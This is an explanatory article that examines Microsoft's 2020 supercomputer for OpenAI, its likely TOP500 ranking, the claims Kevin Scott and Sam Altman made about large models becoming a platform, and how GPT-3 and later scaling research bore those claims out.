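# Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer for OpenAI and the forecast that large AI models would become a platform

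## What Microsoft and OpenAI announced and predicted in May 2020

On 19 May 2020, at Build, its annual conference for software developers, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer for OpenAI, an artificial intelligence research company. The machine was part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, but only OpenAI could use it. In a summary of the conference, Microsoft (2020) said the machine was for training "massive distributed AI models", and the company claimed it was among the five fastest supercomputers in the world. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted that such models would become a platform. A company would train one very large model once, on broad data, and millions of developers would then build applications on it, much as they write programs for a personal computer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that larger systems were an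 important part of training stronger models.

Scott's statement that "AI is becoming a platform" was a forecast, although he phrased it in the present tense. The platform did not yet exist. The supercomputer had one customer, and Microsoft used its own large language models in its products. The forecast was fairly bold because it was about what millions of people outside the company would choose to do.

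### The partnership behind the machine

The supercomputer came out of a July 2019 deal in which Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI* (Bass, 2019) reported that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, the two companies would develop supercomputing technology together, and Microsoft would be OpenAI's preferred partner for turning research into products. OpenAI also agreed to license some of its intellectual property to Microsoft, which could then sell it to others (VentureBeat, 2020).

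Both companies had a commercial reason to want big models to succeed. As Bass pointed out, Microsoft wanted Azure customers and ways to promote Azure's AI services. OpenAI needed money and computing power. Greg Brockman, its co-founder, had told the Financial Times that OpenAI expected to spend the whole billion by 2025 on a system able to run a model the size of a human brain. Since OpenAI trained its models on Azure, much of that money would presumably return to Microsoft.

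Altman had been president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and was one of the Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who started OpenAI in 2015. Scott had been senior vice president of engineering and operations at LinkedIn and had before that overseen engineering for mobile advertising, according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Kevin Scott*.

### From one model per task to one large model

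For most of the history of machine learning, engineers built a separate, fairly small model for each job, such as translating between languages, recognising objects in photographs or transcribing speech. Each model learned from examples that people had labelled by hand. In its written announcement, Microsoft contrasted this with a newer approach, in which a single network learns from billions of pages of public text and then does several of these jobs, some of them better than the specialised models did.

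In February 2020, Microsoft researchers had presented their own text-generating model in *Turing-NLG*. With 17 billion parameters, it was the largest language model published up to then. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. Turing-NLG was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. Each Transformer layer of width *h* has roughly 12*h*² parameters, so Turing-NLG's 78 layers of width 4,256 had about 78 × 12 × 4,256², or 17 billion. The model was twice the size of Nvidia's Megatron, the next largest, and had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-2, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft trains world's largest Transformer language model*.

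Pre-training is the first stage, and it is costly. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by lowering the average of −log *p*, where *p* is that probability. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the text already contains the next token and nobody has to label anything. Microsoft repeated the step 300,000 times, each time on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 157 billion tokens.

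Such a model also needs a large machine because of its size. According to Microsoft's researchers, a model with more than 1.3 billion parameters does not fit on a single GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel, even if the GPU has 32 gigabytes of memory. They therefore split Turing-NLG across four GPUs, a technique called model parallelism. To train it in a reasonable time, they used 256 GPUs to run 64 copies at once on different batches of data and combined the results, which is called data parallelism. The GPUs constantly exchange numbers, so the speed of the network between them matters about as much as the chips themselves. The OpenAI machine had 10,000 GPUs, about forty times as many as Microsoft used for Turing-NLG.

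In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train the pre-trained model further on a smaller set of data for one task or field. Microsoft's researchers wanted Turing-NLG to answer questions in full sentences, rather than highlight a line in a document as a search engine would. They had at most 100,000 examples, each containing a question, a passage and an answer, because such examples are expensive to collect. After training on a few thousand of them, the model outperformed an older system that had gone through the same data several times. The researchers took this as a sign that larger pre-trained models need fewer examples for each new task, and argued that training one large model and sharing it was more efficient than training a new model for every task.

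Scott's idea of a platform depends on that argument, and the evidence for it in early 2020 was suggestive at best. The older system in the comparison was an LSTM, a type of network that predates the Transformer, so the gain may have come partly from the newer design and only partly from size or pre-training. Adaptation also sometimes took a lot of data. To teach Turing-NLG to summarise, the researchers fine-tuned it on nearly every public collection of summaries, about four million examples.

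Microsoft had more practical experience with a related model, which it had built to understand text rather than generate it. Over the previous year the company had fine-tuned this model for several products. It helped to answer questions and write captions in Bing search, picked out key sentences in Word, suggested replies in Outlook, and proposed next steps to salespeople in Dynamics 365. Microsoft said Bing's answers had improved by up to 125 per cent in some markets, but it did not name the markets or the measure, so the figure is hard to use as evidence. The range of products does show that one company was reusing one model in several places.

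Outsiders had much less access. In May Microsoft called Turing-NLG the largest "publicly available" language model in the world, although in February it had offered only a private demonstration to a small group of academics.

### The written announcement and the talk

Scott and Altman made their statements on two occasions, which later accounts can easily conflate. The first was the written announcement of 19 May. The pandemic had moved Build online, and the supercomputer was one of more than 50 announcements, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Build 2020* (2020). The platform prediction in the written text came from Scott and Microsoft. Scott compared a large model to a personal computer, which does not come with everything it will ever do built in. Microsoft described the machine as a first step towards offering other organisations very large models and the means to train them.

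Altman's part in that text is narrower. He said that OpenAI had described its "dream system" and that Microsoft had built it. He also said that OpenAI aimed to develop technology that other people could use, as well as to make research breakthroughs. His one general claim was that "larger-scale systems are an important component in training more powerful models", and he presented even that as something OpenAI was already seeing.

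The second occasion was a talk by Scott, which a VentureBeat column that week (2020) placed on the conference's second day. Microsoft's page *Kevin Scott* (2022) dates it to 20 May. Altman joined as a guest about halfway through the recording and showed a model that wrote computer code from English instructions. Neither VentureBeat nor Datamation, in *Microsoft Moves Toward AI That Creates Offspring*, quoted him. Datamation's paraphrase includes no prediction, only Altman's account of a massive language model that had turned out to do things nobody had at first expected, such as generating code from a comment.

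Altman had made more specific predictions three months before the May announcement, at a conference in San Francisco in February 2020. According to the transcript in Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, he expected an "explosion in the next few years" of systems that could understand and generate language. He thought these systems would make people really feel powerful AI for the first time, because they could have a conversation with it that made sense. He also said that the largest models researchers could train had grown in size about eightfold a year for eight years, and that this rate would continue for about five more. Taken literally, that means a further increase of 8⁵, or roughly 33,000 times, by early 2025.

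In the same conversation, Altman described an idea similar to Scott's platform. He said that only a handful of companies would be able to train the largest models, but that running a trained model costs far less than training it, so those few would have to find ways to share their models with everyone else. But he thought the field probably still lacked some big ideas it would need "to go all the way", and he expected progress to stall at times.

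### Six claims and what would have counted against them

The written announcement contains six claims that later events could bear out or contradict.

| | Claim | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The machine ranks among the world's five fastest supercomputers | Microsoft |
| (b) | Larger systems are an important component in training stronger models | Altman |
| (c) | One model, trained once, can serve many tasks with light adaptation | Microsoft |
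| (d) | Such models become a platform for millions of developers | Scott |
| (e) | Combining language and vision brings applications that were then hard to imagine | Scott |
| (f) | Microsoft will open-source its Turing models and offer large models through Azure and GitHub | Microsoft |

None of the six came with a date or a probability, and only the top-five ranking has a clear threshold. Microsoft would begin to open-source its models "soon", and larger systems were "important". Elsewhere in the conference material, Microsoft's *Book of News* (2020) does give a firm date. Microsoft promised to release in June 2020 some of the techniques it had developed to train Turing, as part of a free software tool called ONNX Runtime. But the date of a software release has little bearing on whether large models would become a platform.

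The speakers were also selling what they were forecasting. Scott compared the supercomputer to a Formula 1 car, whose innovations end up in family cars, and said that the work was "making all of Azure better". Their commercial interest does not make the forecast wrong, but it does mean that they could bring about some of the outcomes themselves. Because Microsoft could decide to sell a large model but could not decide whether millions of developers would want one, the developers' response is a better test of the forecast than any product launch.

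Claim (e), on language and vision, is almost impossible to disprove as Scott phrased it, because nobody wrote down in 2020 which applications were hard to imagine. Microsoft's examples, automatic image captions in Office and better image search in Bing, were modest. A fair test requires more than these, so the claim would have failed if text and image models had stayed separate, or if combined models had done little beyond captioning and search.

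Scott's prediction about the platform, (d), has a weak and a strong reading. He spoke of "making that model available for millions of developers", which a company could do even if few developers used the model. The strong reading, and the only interesting one, is that millions of developers would build on the models. It would have counted against Scott if most developers had kept training small models of their own, or if the large models had stayed inside their makers' products. If developers had built on a competitor's platform, that would have supported Scott's view of the technology but disappointed Microsoft.

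Claim (c), that one model can serve many tasks, would have been weaker if specialised models had kept outperforming general ones on most tasks, or if general models had needed nearly as many labelled examples as a new model would. Microsoft also qualified this claim, saying only that a single large model did "some" tasks better.

Altman's claim about larger systems, (b), needs more care, because people already disagreed about how much computing power contributed to progress. VentureBeat cited two OpenAI analyses. One found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000 times between 2012 and 2018. This shows how much laboratories were willing to spend, but not how much of the progress came from that spending. The other found that better methods had halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification,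 every 16 months since 2012. The two findings are compatible, since a laboratory can use better methods and a bigger machine at once, and Altman had called larger systems only one component. The cleanest test of his claim compares models that differ in little except size. Altman would have been wrong if the larger models had stopped improving, or if small systems had regularly produced models as strong. OpenAI published such a comparison later in May, with GPT-3.

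The promise to release the Turing models and offer large models to customers, (f), is simpler to check, at least in part, because it depends on whether developers can download the models and whether Azure offers large ones. It is not entirely clear what "begin" commits a company to, since Microsoft could have released one small Turing model and kept the 17-billion-parameter one.

Microsoft claimed that the machine ranked among the world's top five supercomputers. The TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers published twice a year, ranks machines by a benchmark result that their owners submit. A result below that of the fifth machine on the list would have refuted the claim, but Microsoft did not have to submit one. Its written announcement gave processor counts and a network speed, but no benchmark score.

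## The supercomputer and its claimed place in the world's top five

Microsoft said the machine had more than 285,000 CPU cores (the processing units of ordinary computer chips), 10,000 GPUs, and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. It would not name the chips. The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* reported, citing industry sources, that the GPUs were Nvidia's V100 and the CPUs came from AMD's "Rome" generation. Scott told reporters that the company had deployed the system in six months "from start to finish" because it could build on Azure's existing infrastructure (SDxCentral, 2020).

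Microsoft built the machine quickly, given its early doubts. The Star's *Microsoft strung together tens of thousands of chips* later reported that when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it had nothing like what OpenAI needed and was not sure it could build something so big in Azure without it breaking. Buying 10,000 GPUs was easier than making them work as one computer.

### How thousands of GPUs train one model

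Training on such a machine combines model parallelism and data parallelism, as it had for Turing-NLG. In the version of model parallelism that Microsoft described in its announcement, engineers put different layers on different machines, and each machine passes its results to the one that holds the next layers. With many copies of this arrangement running at once, a training step in its simplest form goes like this:

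1. Every copy predicts the tokens in its batch and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the error.
2. The GPUs exchange their gradients and average them. With *N* copies, the average is *g* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)/*N*, where *n* = *N*. Engineers call this exchange an allreduce.
3. Every copy changes its parameters by −*ηg*, where *η* is a small step size. Because all the copies make the same change, they stay identical.

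Microsoft explained in a 2023 account of the project that the exchange must finish before the GPUs can start the next chunk of work. A rough calculation shows why the network matters. At two bytes for each of its 17 billion parameters, Turing-NLG's gradient came to 34 gigabytes, or 272 gigabits. A 400-gigabit connection can send that in about 0.7 seconds, while a 10-gigabit connection needs about 27 seconds. Over the 300,000 steps of Turing-NLG's training, sending would take about 2.4 days on the faster connection and 94 days on the slower one. These figures are only a guide, because real systems send more data than this and hide some of the delay by calculating and sending at the same time. Adding more GPUs shortens the calculation but leaves the exchange about as long as before.

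One faulty GPU can also hold up all the others, and a training run lasts for weeks. Nidhi Chappell, Microsoft's head of product for Azure high-performance computing, said in the 2023 account that the company was connecting more GPUs than the suppliers of the chips and network equipment had ever tested together.

Better software can train a larger model on the same hardware. DeepSpeed, a free library that Microsoft first released in February 2020, does this mainly by removing duplicate data from GPU memory. In ordinary data parallelism, each GPU stores a full set of gradients and the running averages used to adjust each parameter. DeepSpeed's method, ZeRO, divides these records among the GPUs, which leaves more memory for the model itself. Each GPU updates only its share of the parameters and sends the result to the others.

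According to Microsoft, the version of DeepSpeed it released at Build let the same machines train models more than 15 times as large, and train 10 times as fast, as they could without it. Microsoft did not say in the announcement which models it had compared or whether a single run achieved both gains. Unlike the supercomputer, which only OpenAI could use, DeepSpeed was available for anyone to download.

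### What the TOP500 measures

The TOP500 list ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark introduced by the computer scientist Jack Dongarra. The computer solves a dense system of linear equations, in which almost every unknown appears in every equation. It must use LU factorisation with partial pivoting, a standard method that rewrites the table of coefficients as the product of two triangular tables and reorders the rows to limit rounding errors. For *n* equations this takes about ⅔*n*³ arithmetic operations, according to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*. The speed is the number of operations divided by the running time.

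Solving ten million equations, for example, takes about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Summit, an American government machine that led the list in November 2019, ran at 148.6 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a million billion operations per second), so it would need about 75 minutes.

The list gives two speeds for each machine. Rmax, which determines the ranking, is the speed its owners measured on the Linpack benchmark. Rpeak is the theoretical speed the chips would reach if they never had to wait for data. John D. Cook's *Colossus versus El Capitan* points out that a Linpack run depends heavily on the network near the end, and that the machine has to run for hours without crashing and produce a correct answer. Some commercial owners do not submit a result because a place on the list is not a priority for them.

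Microsoft did not submit a benchmark result for the OpenAI machine to the TOP500. A spokesperson told The Register that the company was "not able to provide the system's benchmark processing speed", but said the machine would rank in the top five. Scott told reporters that because Microsoft had not gone through the TOP500 process, "we can't make definitive claims", but he believed the machine was "probably right around the fifth most powerful". The written announcement did not include this caveat. Later in 2020, in a review of its year in supercomputing, Microsoft called the system "comparable to the top five supercomputers in the world", a vaguer claim that is easier to defend.

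### An estimate from similar machines

Other owners did submit results for machines with V100s, and these allow a fair estimate of what Microsoft would have measured. Summit has 27,648 of the chips, according to Atchley (2018), in *Summit Architecture Overview*. Its Linpack speed therefore works out at

148,600 ÷ 27,648 ≈ 5.4 teraflop/s per GPU,

where a teraflop/s is a thousandth of a petaflop/s. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would reach about 54 petaflop/s. Sierra, a similar machine with 17,280 V100s, gives almost the same answer, about 55.

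The right number to divide by is 27,648 GPUs, or six for each of Summit's 4,608 nodes (servers). The Next Platform counted that many nodes and a total of 2.41 million cores, which matches the core count on the TOP500 list. The TOP500 describes Summit as having only 4,356 nodes, which would mean fewer GPUs and a slightly higher estimate.

Comparisons with Summit and Sierra may slightly overstate the performance of Microsoft's machine, because IBM designed the servers in those two systems to move data quickly between CPUs and GPUs. Two machines that paired V100s with Intel processors were less efficient. Italy's HPC5 reached 69 per cent of its theoretical peak and Japan's ABCI 61 per cent, against 74 per cent for Summit. Atchley gives the V100's peak as 7.5 teraflop/s, or 75 petaflop/s for 10,000. At the efficiency of the Italian and Japanese machines, Microsoft's would have reached between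 46 and 51 petaflop/s.

The CPU cores could have added several more petaflop/s. Frontera, a Texas supercomputer without GPUs, reached 23.5 petaflop/s in tests with 448,448 Intel cores, so 285,000 of those cores would give about 15. AMD's Rome cores do half as many high-precision operations per clock cycle, so about 7 is more realistic, provided Microsoft could have used all the cores in the same run. Under favorable conditions, the whole machine might have reached about 61 petaflop/s.

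When Microsoft made its claim, the latest ranking was TOP500's *November 2019* (2019). The next two were TOP500's *June 2020* (2020) and the November list described in TOP500's *Highlights* (2020). The table gives measured speeds in petaflop/s, and its last row uses the central estimate of 54 for the OpenAI machine.

| Place | November 2019 | June 2020 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tianhe-2A, 61.4 | Sunway TaihuLight, 93.0 | Sunway TaihuLight, 93.0 |
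| 5 | Frontera, 23.5 | Tianhe-2A, 61.4 | Selene, 63.5 |
| 6 | Piz Daint, 21.2 | HPC5, 35.5 | Tianhe-2A, 61.4 |
| 7 | Trinity, 20.2 | Selene, 27.6 | JUWELS Booster Module, 44.1 |
| OpenAI's machine (estimate) | fifth | sixth | seventh |

The claim was very probably true on 19 May 2020, but probably out of date about a month later. The machine would have taken fifth place on the November 2019 list even at 24 petaflop/s, which would be less than half of Summit's speed per GPU. In June 2020, Japan's Fugaku entered the list at the top with 415.5 petaflop/s and pushed Tianhe-2A, a Chinese government machine, down to fifth. Microsoft would then have needed more than 61.4 petaflop/s to stay in the top five, which was possible only if nearly everything had gone right, CPU cores included.

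Some press reports made misleading comparisons with other supercomputers. The Register put the machine somewhere between a "38-PFLOPS" Frontera and a "200-PFLOPS" Summit, but those are theoretical peaks, and the measured speeds were 23.5 and 148.6 PFLOPS. Comparing the OpenAI machine's peak of 75 PFLOPS with Tianhe-2A's measured 61.4 would wrongly have put it fourth. WinBuzzer (2020) wrote of the machine's "minimum and peak performance", although Microsoft had published neither, and was impressed that it used fewer cores than any other system in the top five. That difference came from how the cores were counted, since the TOP500 total for Summit includes 80 cores for every V100. By the same rule, the OpenAI machine had about 1.1 million cores, more than twice as many as Frontera.

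### Why a Linpack score says little about training

Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Many scientific simulations need that precision, but neural networks tolerate much less, and engineers usually do much of the training in 16 bits. The V100 has special circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, and Atchley puts its peak speed there at 120 teraflop/s, sixteen times its 64-bit speed. For 10,000 GPUs that makes 1,200 petaflop/s, or 1.2 exaflop/s, but the extra speed would not have counted towards a place on the list.

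Even by this measure, the machine was not the largest. Summit's 16-bit peak was 3.3 exaflop/s, and by 2018 researchers had used it to run, at a sustained 1.0 exaflop/s, a neural network that detects extreme weather. But scientists from many fields share Summit, while OpenAI had Azure's machine to itself. Exclusive use probably mattered more to a laboratory that wanted to train one model for weeks than ranking a few places higher.

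The TOP500's organisers have recognised the gap. In 2020 they also reported results from HPL-AI, a newer benchmark that allows lower precision, on which Fugaku reached 1.4 exaflop/s in June and 2.0 in November. The main list's rules remain strict, and Lockwood (2025) argued in *SC'25 recap* that they make little sense now that so many chips specialise in low precision. His example was the Ozaki scheme, a method the rules forbid even though it can match the accuracy of 64-bit hardware and run much faster. But even a looser benchmark would still measure how fast a machine solves equations, and an AI laboratory cares more about how many tokens the machine can process in a day.

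### The machines that followed

Microsoft did submit results for some later machines. Endicott reported in *Microsoft Azure supercomputer pushes its way into the top 10* that Voyager came tenth in November 2021 with 30.05 petaflop/s. It used Nvidia's next GPU, the A100, in a type of Azure server that Microsoft had announced for general customers a year earlier. This somewhat supports Scott's comparison with Formula 1, since hardware much like OpenAI's had reached ordinary customers fairly soon. In 2023 Eric Boyd, who ran Microsoft's AI platform, said that when other customers asked for the same style of infrastructure, "that's the standard way we do it".

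The next machine for OpenAI never appeared on the list. According to Scott (2024), in *Microsoft Build 2024*, Microsoft delivered it in 2022 and OpenAI used it to train GPT-4, as it had used the first to train GPT-3. Scott had to describe the growth "without mentioning numbers", so he compared the 2020 machine to a shark, the 2022 machine to an orca, and the one Microsoft had just deployed to a whale. The comparison ranks the machines by size but gives little idea of how much larger each one was, because it is unclear whether he meant the animals' length or their weight.

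The figures for Eagle are firmer. It came third in November 2023, with 14,400 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and a measured speed of 561.2 petaflop/s (TOP500, 2026). That is about ten times the estimated speed of the 2020 machine, with less than one and a half times as many GPUs, which implies that each H100 was about seven times as fast as a V100. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said Eagle was only a "tiny fraction" of a larger system, according to Lockwood's record of Microsoft's public statements. In May 2024 Russinovich said that Microsoft had since added the equivalent of five Eagles a month. Over six months that comes to about 430,000 H100s, or 43 times the number of GPUs in the 2020 machine, although Microsoft spread them over many sites.

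By 2025 Microsoft was building on that scale in one place. At Build that May, Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, showed pictures of a data centre under construction that would hold a single cluster of "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Lockwood thought the site strongly resembled a 450-megawatt one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, the cluster would have at least 20 times as many GPUs as the 2020 machine.

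The multiple for computing power is much larger. Later in 2025 Microsoft opened a smaller cluster for OpenAI with 4,608 of the slightly newer GB300 GPUs. Buck's *Microsoft Azure Unveils World's First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI* gives the peak speed of one rack of 72 as 1.44 exaflop/s, more than the 1.2 exaflop/s of the entire 2020 machine. However, the rack's figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, and chips tend to run about twice as fast each time the numbers halve in length. Even if the figure is divided by four to adjust for this, 200,000 such GPUs would have several hundred times the peak speed of the 2020 machine. The network is also faster, with 800 gigabits per second for each GPU, compared with 400 shared among all the GPUs in a server in 2020.

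Microsoft has since connected its Wisconsin site to another in Atlanta so that both can work on the same training job, TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* reported. Russinovich said training now needed "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". These are only Microsoft's sites, and OpenAI has since become free to use other clouds too.

The TOP500 has become a poor guide to who has the most hardware for AI. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026), and its top ten machines had not changed since June. Eagle, by then three years old, was still seventh. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers*, attributed the slowdown to AI data centres taking up the new hardware.

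## GPT-3 as the first test of very large models

On 28 May 2020, nine days after Microsoft's announcement, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as Turing-NLG. The researchers tested whether such a large model could do a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. Their results were early public evidence on Altman's claim that May that larger systems help to produce stronger models, and on Microsoft's claim the same month that one model can serve many tasks with light adaptation.

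### Eight models that differed mainly in size

The researchers trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. About 60 per cent of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from books, Wikipedia and a more selective collection of web pages. The models shared the same basic design and data, though a few settings, such as the step size, varied. A larger model does more arithmetic for every token, so the largest needed about 1,400 times as much computing as the smallest.

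They then tested the models in three ways. In the zero-shot condition the input contained only an instruction, in the one-shot condition it also contained one worked example, and in the few-shot condition it contained as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. A few-shot prompt for translation, shortened from the paper's own illustration, looks like this:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
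peppermint => menthe poivrée
cheese =>
```

The model predicts the next tokens, as it did in pre-training, and the most likely continuation of this pattern is "fromage". Its parameters do not change. Fine-tuning produces an altered copy of a model for each task, but the same copy of GPT-3 can translate for one user and answer quiz questions for the next.

The table gives GPT-3's scores on five of the tests. CoQA and QuAC use F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

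| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (conversation about a text) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| QuAC (student's questions to a teacher) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE (high-school English exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

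The TriviaQA result is more impressive because the earlier system had been fine-tuned and could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had to answer from memory. GPT-3 was far behind on RACE and QuAC, and examples hardly helped. It also did badly at comparing two pieces of text. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The seven smaller models did no better than chance, about 33 per cent. On the third and last round of questions, GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system.

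Some test questions had probably been in the training text. The researchers had tried to remove them, but a bug caused their filter to miss some, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They estimated that the effect was small on most tests, and they marked or left out the results they trusted least.

The comparison between sizes matters more for Altman's claim than any single score. The models' average error in predicting text fell along a power law, *L* = *aC*^(−*b*), where *C* is the computing used in training and *a* and *b* are constants, so every tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by the same percentage. Earlier work had found this pattern, and the new models followed it over a further increase in computing of about 100 times, with only a slight departure. Scores on most tasks also rose with size, although not always smoothly. Arithmetic scores jumped between the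 model with 13 billion parameters and the one with 175 billion, the only one that could reliably add two-digit numbers.

Larger models also benefited more from the examples. On LAMBADA, a fill-in-the-blank prompt with several examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 per cent but raised GPT-3's by 10 per cent. The researchers found the same pattern on many tasks. If it is general, size helped make light adaptation possible.

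### Prompts instead of fine-tuning

Microsoft had expected customers to adapt large models by fine-tuning them. Luis Vargas, who led its AI at Scale programme, said in the May announcement that an organisation could give a model "a graduate degree" in business, healthcare or law by training it further on that field's vocabulary. OpenAI did not fine-tune GPT-3. Brown and colleagues objected that fine-tuning usually needs thousands of labelled examples for every new task, and that a large model trained on such a narrow set may learn its accidental patterns.

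The clearest evidence that prompting needs far fewer examples than fine-tuning comes from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, or 256 in all. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller Google model, averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples. But the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, so developers who had plenty of labelled data and cared about only one task still had good reason to train a specialised model.

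Microsoft's claim that one model could do several jobs, and "some" of them better than specialised models, therefore passed its first test. A stronger claim, that a general model would beat specialised models at most tasks, would have failed in 2020. The move from fine-tuning to prompting helped Scott's platform forecast, because anyone who can write an instruction and a few examples can adapt a model by prompting. Fine-tuning requires a data set, some GPUs and someone who knows how to use them, and there were not millions of developers with all three.

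### The training run and the machine

A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a Transformer at six operations per parameter per token. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and calculating the gradient takes about twice as much work again. For GPT-3 that gives

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

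At the 16-bit peak of 1.2 exaflop/s, 10,000 V100s would finish in about three days. Real training is much slower, because the GPUs also have to exchange data. OpenAI measured 24.6 teraflop/s per GPU, about a fifth of the peak, and shared the figure with Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. At that speed the run takes

(3.15 × 10²³) ÷ (10,000 × 24.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.28 million seconds, or 14.8 days.

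Patterson and colleagues also arrived at 14.8 days, and estimated that the run used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. Their result doesn't independently confirm the first, since both calculations use the same measured speed and nearly the same total amount of computation. An earlier estimate in *Carbontracker* (2020) was much lower, at about 28,000 GPU-days (310 GPUs for 90 days), because it assumed that every GPU ran at its peak speed. The measured speed gives 148,000 GPU-days.

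The number of GPUs is less certain than the speed. Patterson and colleagues inferred the figure of 10,000 from an Nvidia press release. In their only sentence on hardware, Brown and colleagues wrote that they had trained all the models on V100 GPUs in "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". If OpenAI used half of the machine, training the largest model would have taken about a month.

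That sentence does not name the supercomputer either, but the type of GPU matches press reports about the machine, and only OpenAI had access to it. Scott also said in 2024 that GPT-3 was trained on it. The link is therefore close to certain, though the machine may not have been complete when the training began.

### Whether OpenAI already knew the result

Training GPT-3 would have taken nearly 15 days even on all 10,000 GPUs, but the paper appeared only nine days after the announcement, and the researchers also had to test eight models and write up the results. OpenAI had almost certainly finished training GPT-3 before 19 May. When Altman said that his company was "seeing" larger systems produce stronger models, he very likely knew the unpublished results of the biggest such experiment anyone had run, so he deserves little credit for predicting them.

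It is less clear how much Scott knew. He had probably seen some of what OpenAI's models could do, since Microsoft had supplied the machine and Altman demonstrated a code-writing model in Scott's talk the next day.

But Scott and Altman could not learn from benchmark scores whether developers would want to use GPT-3. At Scott's 2024 talk, Altman recalled that when OpenAI first offered the model to developers, some people thought it was "cool" but narrow. He said OpenAI's own early impression of its language model was "kind of impressive and kind of not". People who had read every result in the paper could still reasonably doubt that millions of developers would build on such a model, so Scott was making a real forecast when he predicted a platform. Altman's claim was a forecast only if it meant that larger systems would keep helping after GPT-3.

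### Scale after GPT-3

Brown and colleagues quote critics of scaling who had noted earlier in 2020 that doubling the size of a model added only 1.5 per cent on LAMBADA, and who concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 beat the previous record on LAMBADA by 8 points with no examples in its prompt and by 18 with several. The critics could fairly answer that size did not explain all of this gain, because the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters, when given several examples, outscored the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG.

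Their case grew stronger in 2022. GPT-3 had read only 1.7 tokens for each of its parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the best ratio was about 20. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed GPT-3 on most tests. The same ratio shows what OpenAI could have done with its computing budget. If *N* is the number of parameters, then

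6 × *N* × 20*N* = 3.15 × 10²³, so *N* ≈ 51 billion.

A model less than a third of GPT-3's size, trained on about a trillion tokens, would have made better use of the machine. This is a good argument against judging models by their parameter counts. It is a weak argument against large systems, because training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, nearly twice as many as GPT-3.

Training on human feedback was a more serious challenge. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People first write good answers for the model to imitate, then rank several of the model's own answers from best to worst. The researchers train a second model to predict these rankings, and adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter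 model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, which matters a great deal to developers, though it did not know more than GPT-3.

Reasoning models added a source of progress that does not depend on larger pre-training runs. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the approaches that led to correct answers more likely. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, the average error in predicting text. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that reasoning models brought a one-off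 jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

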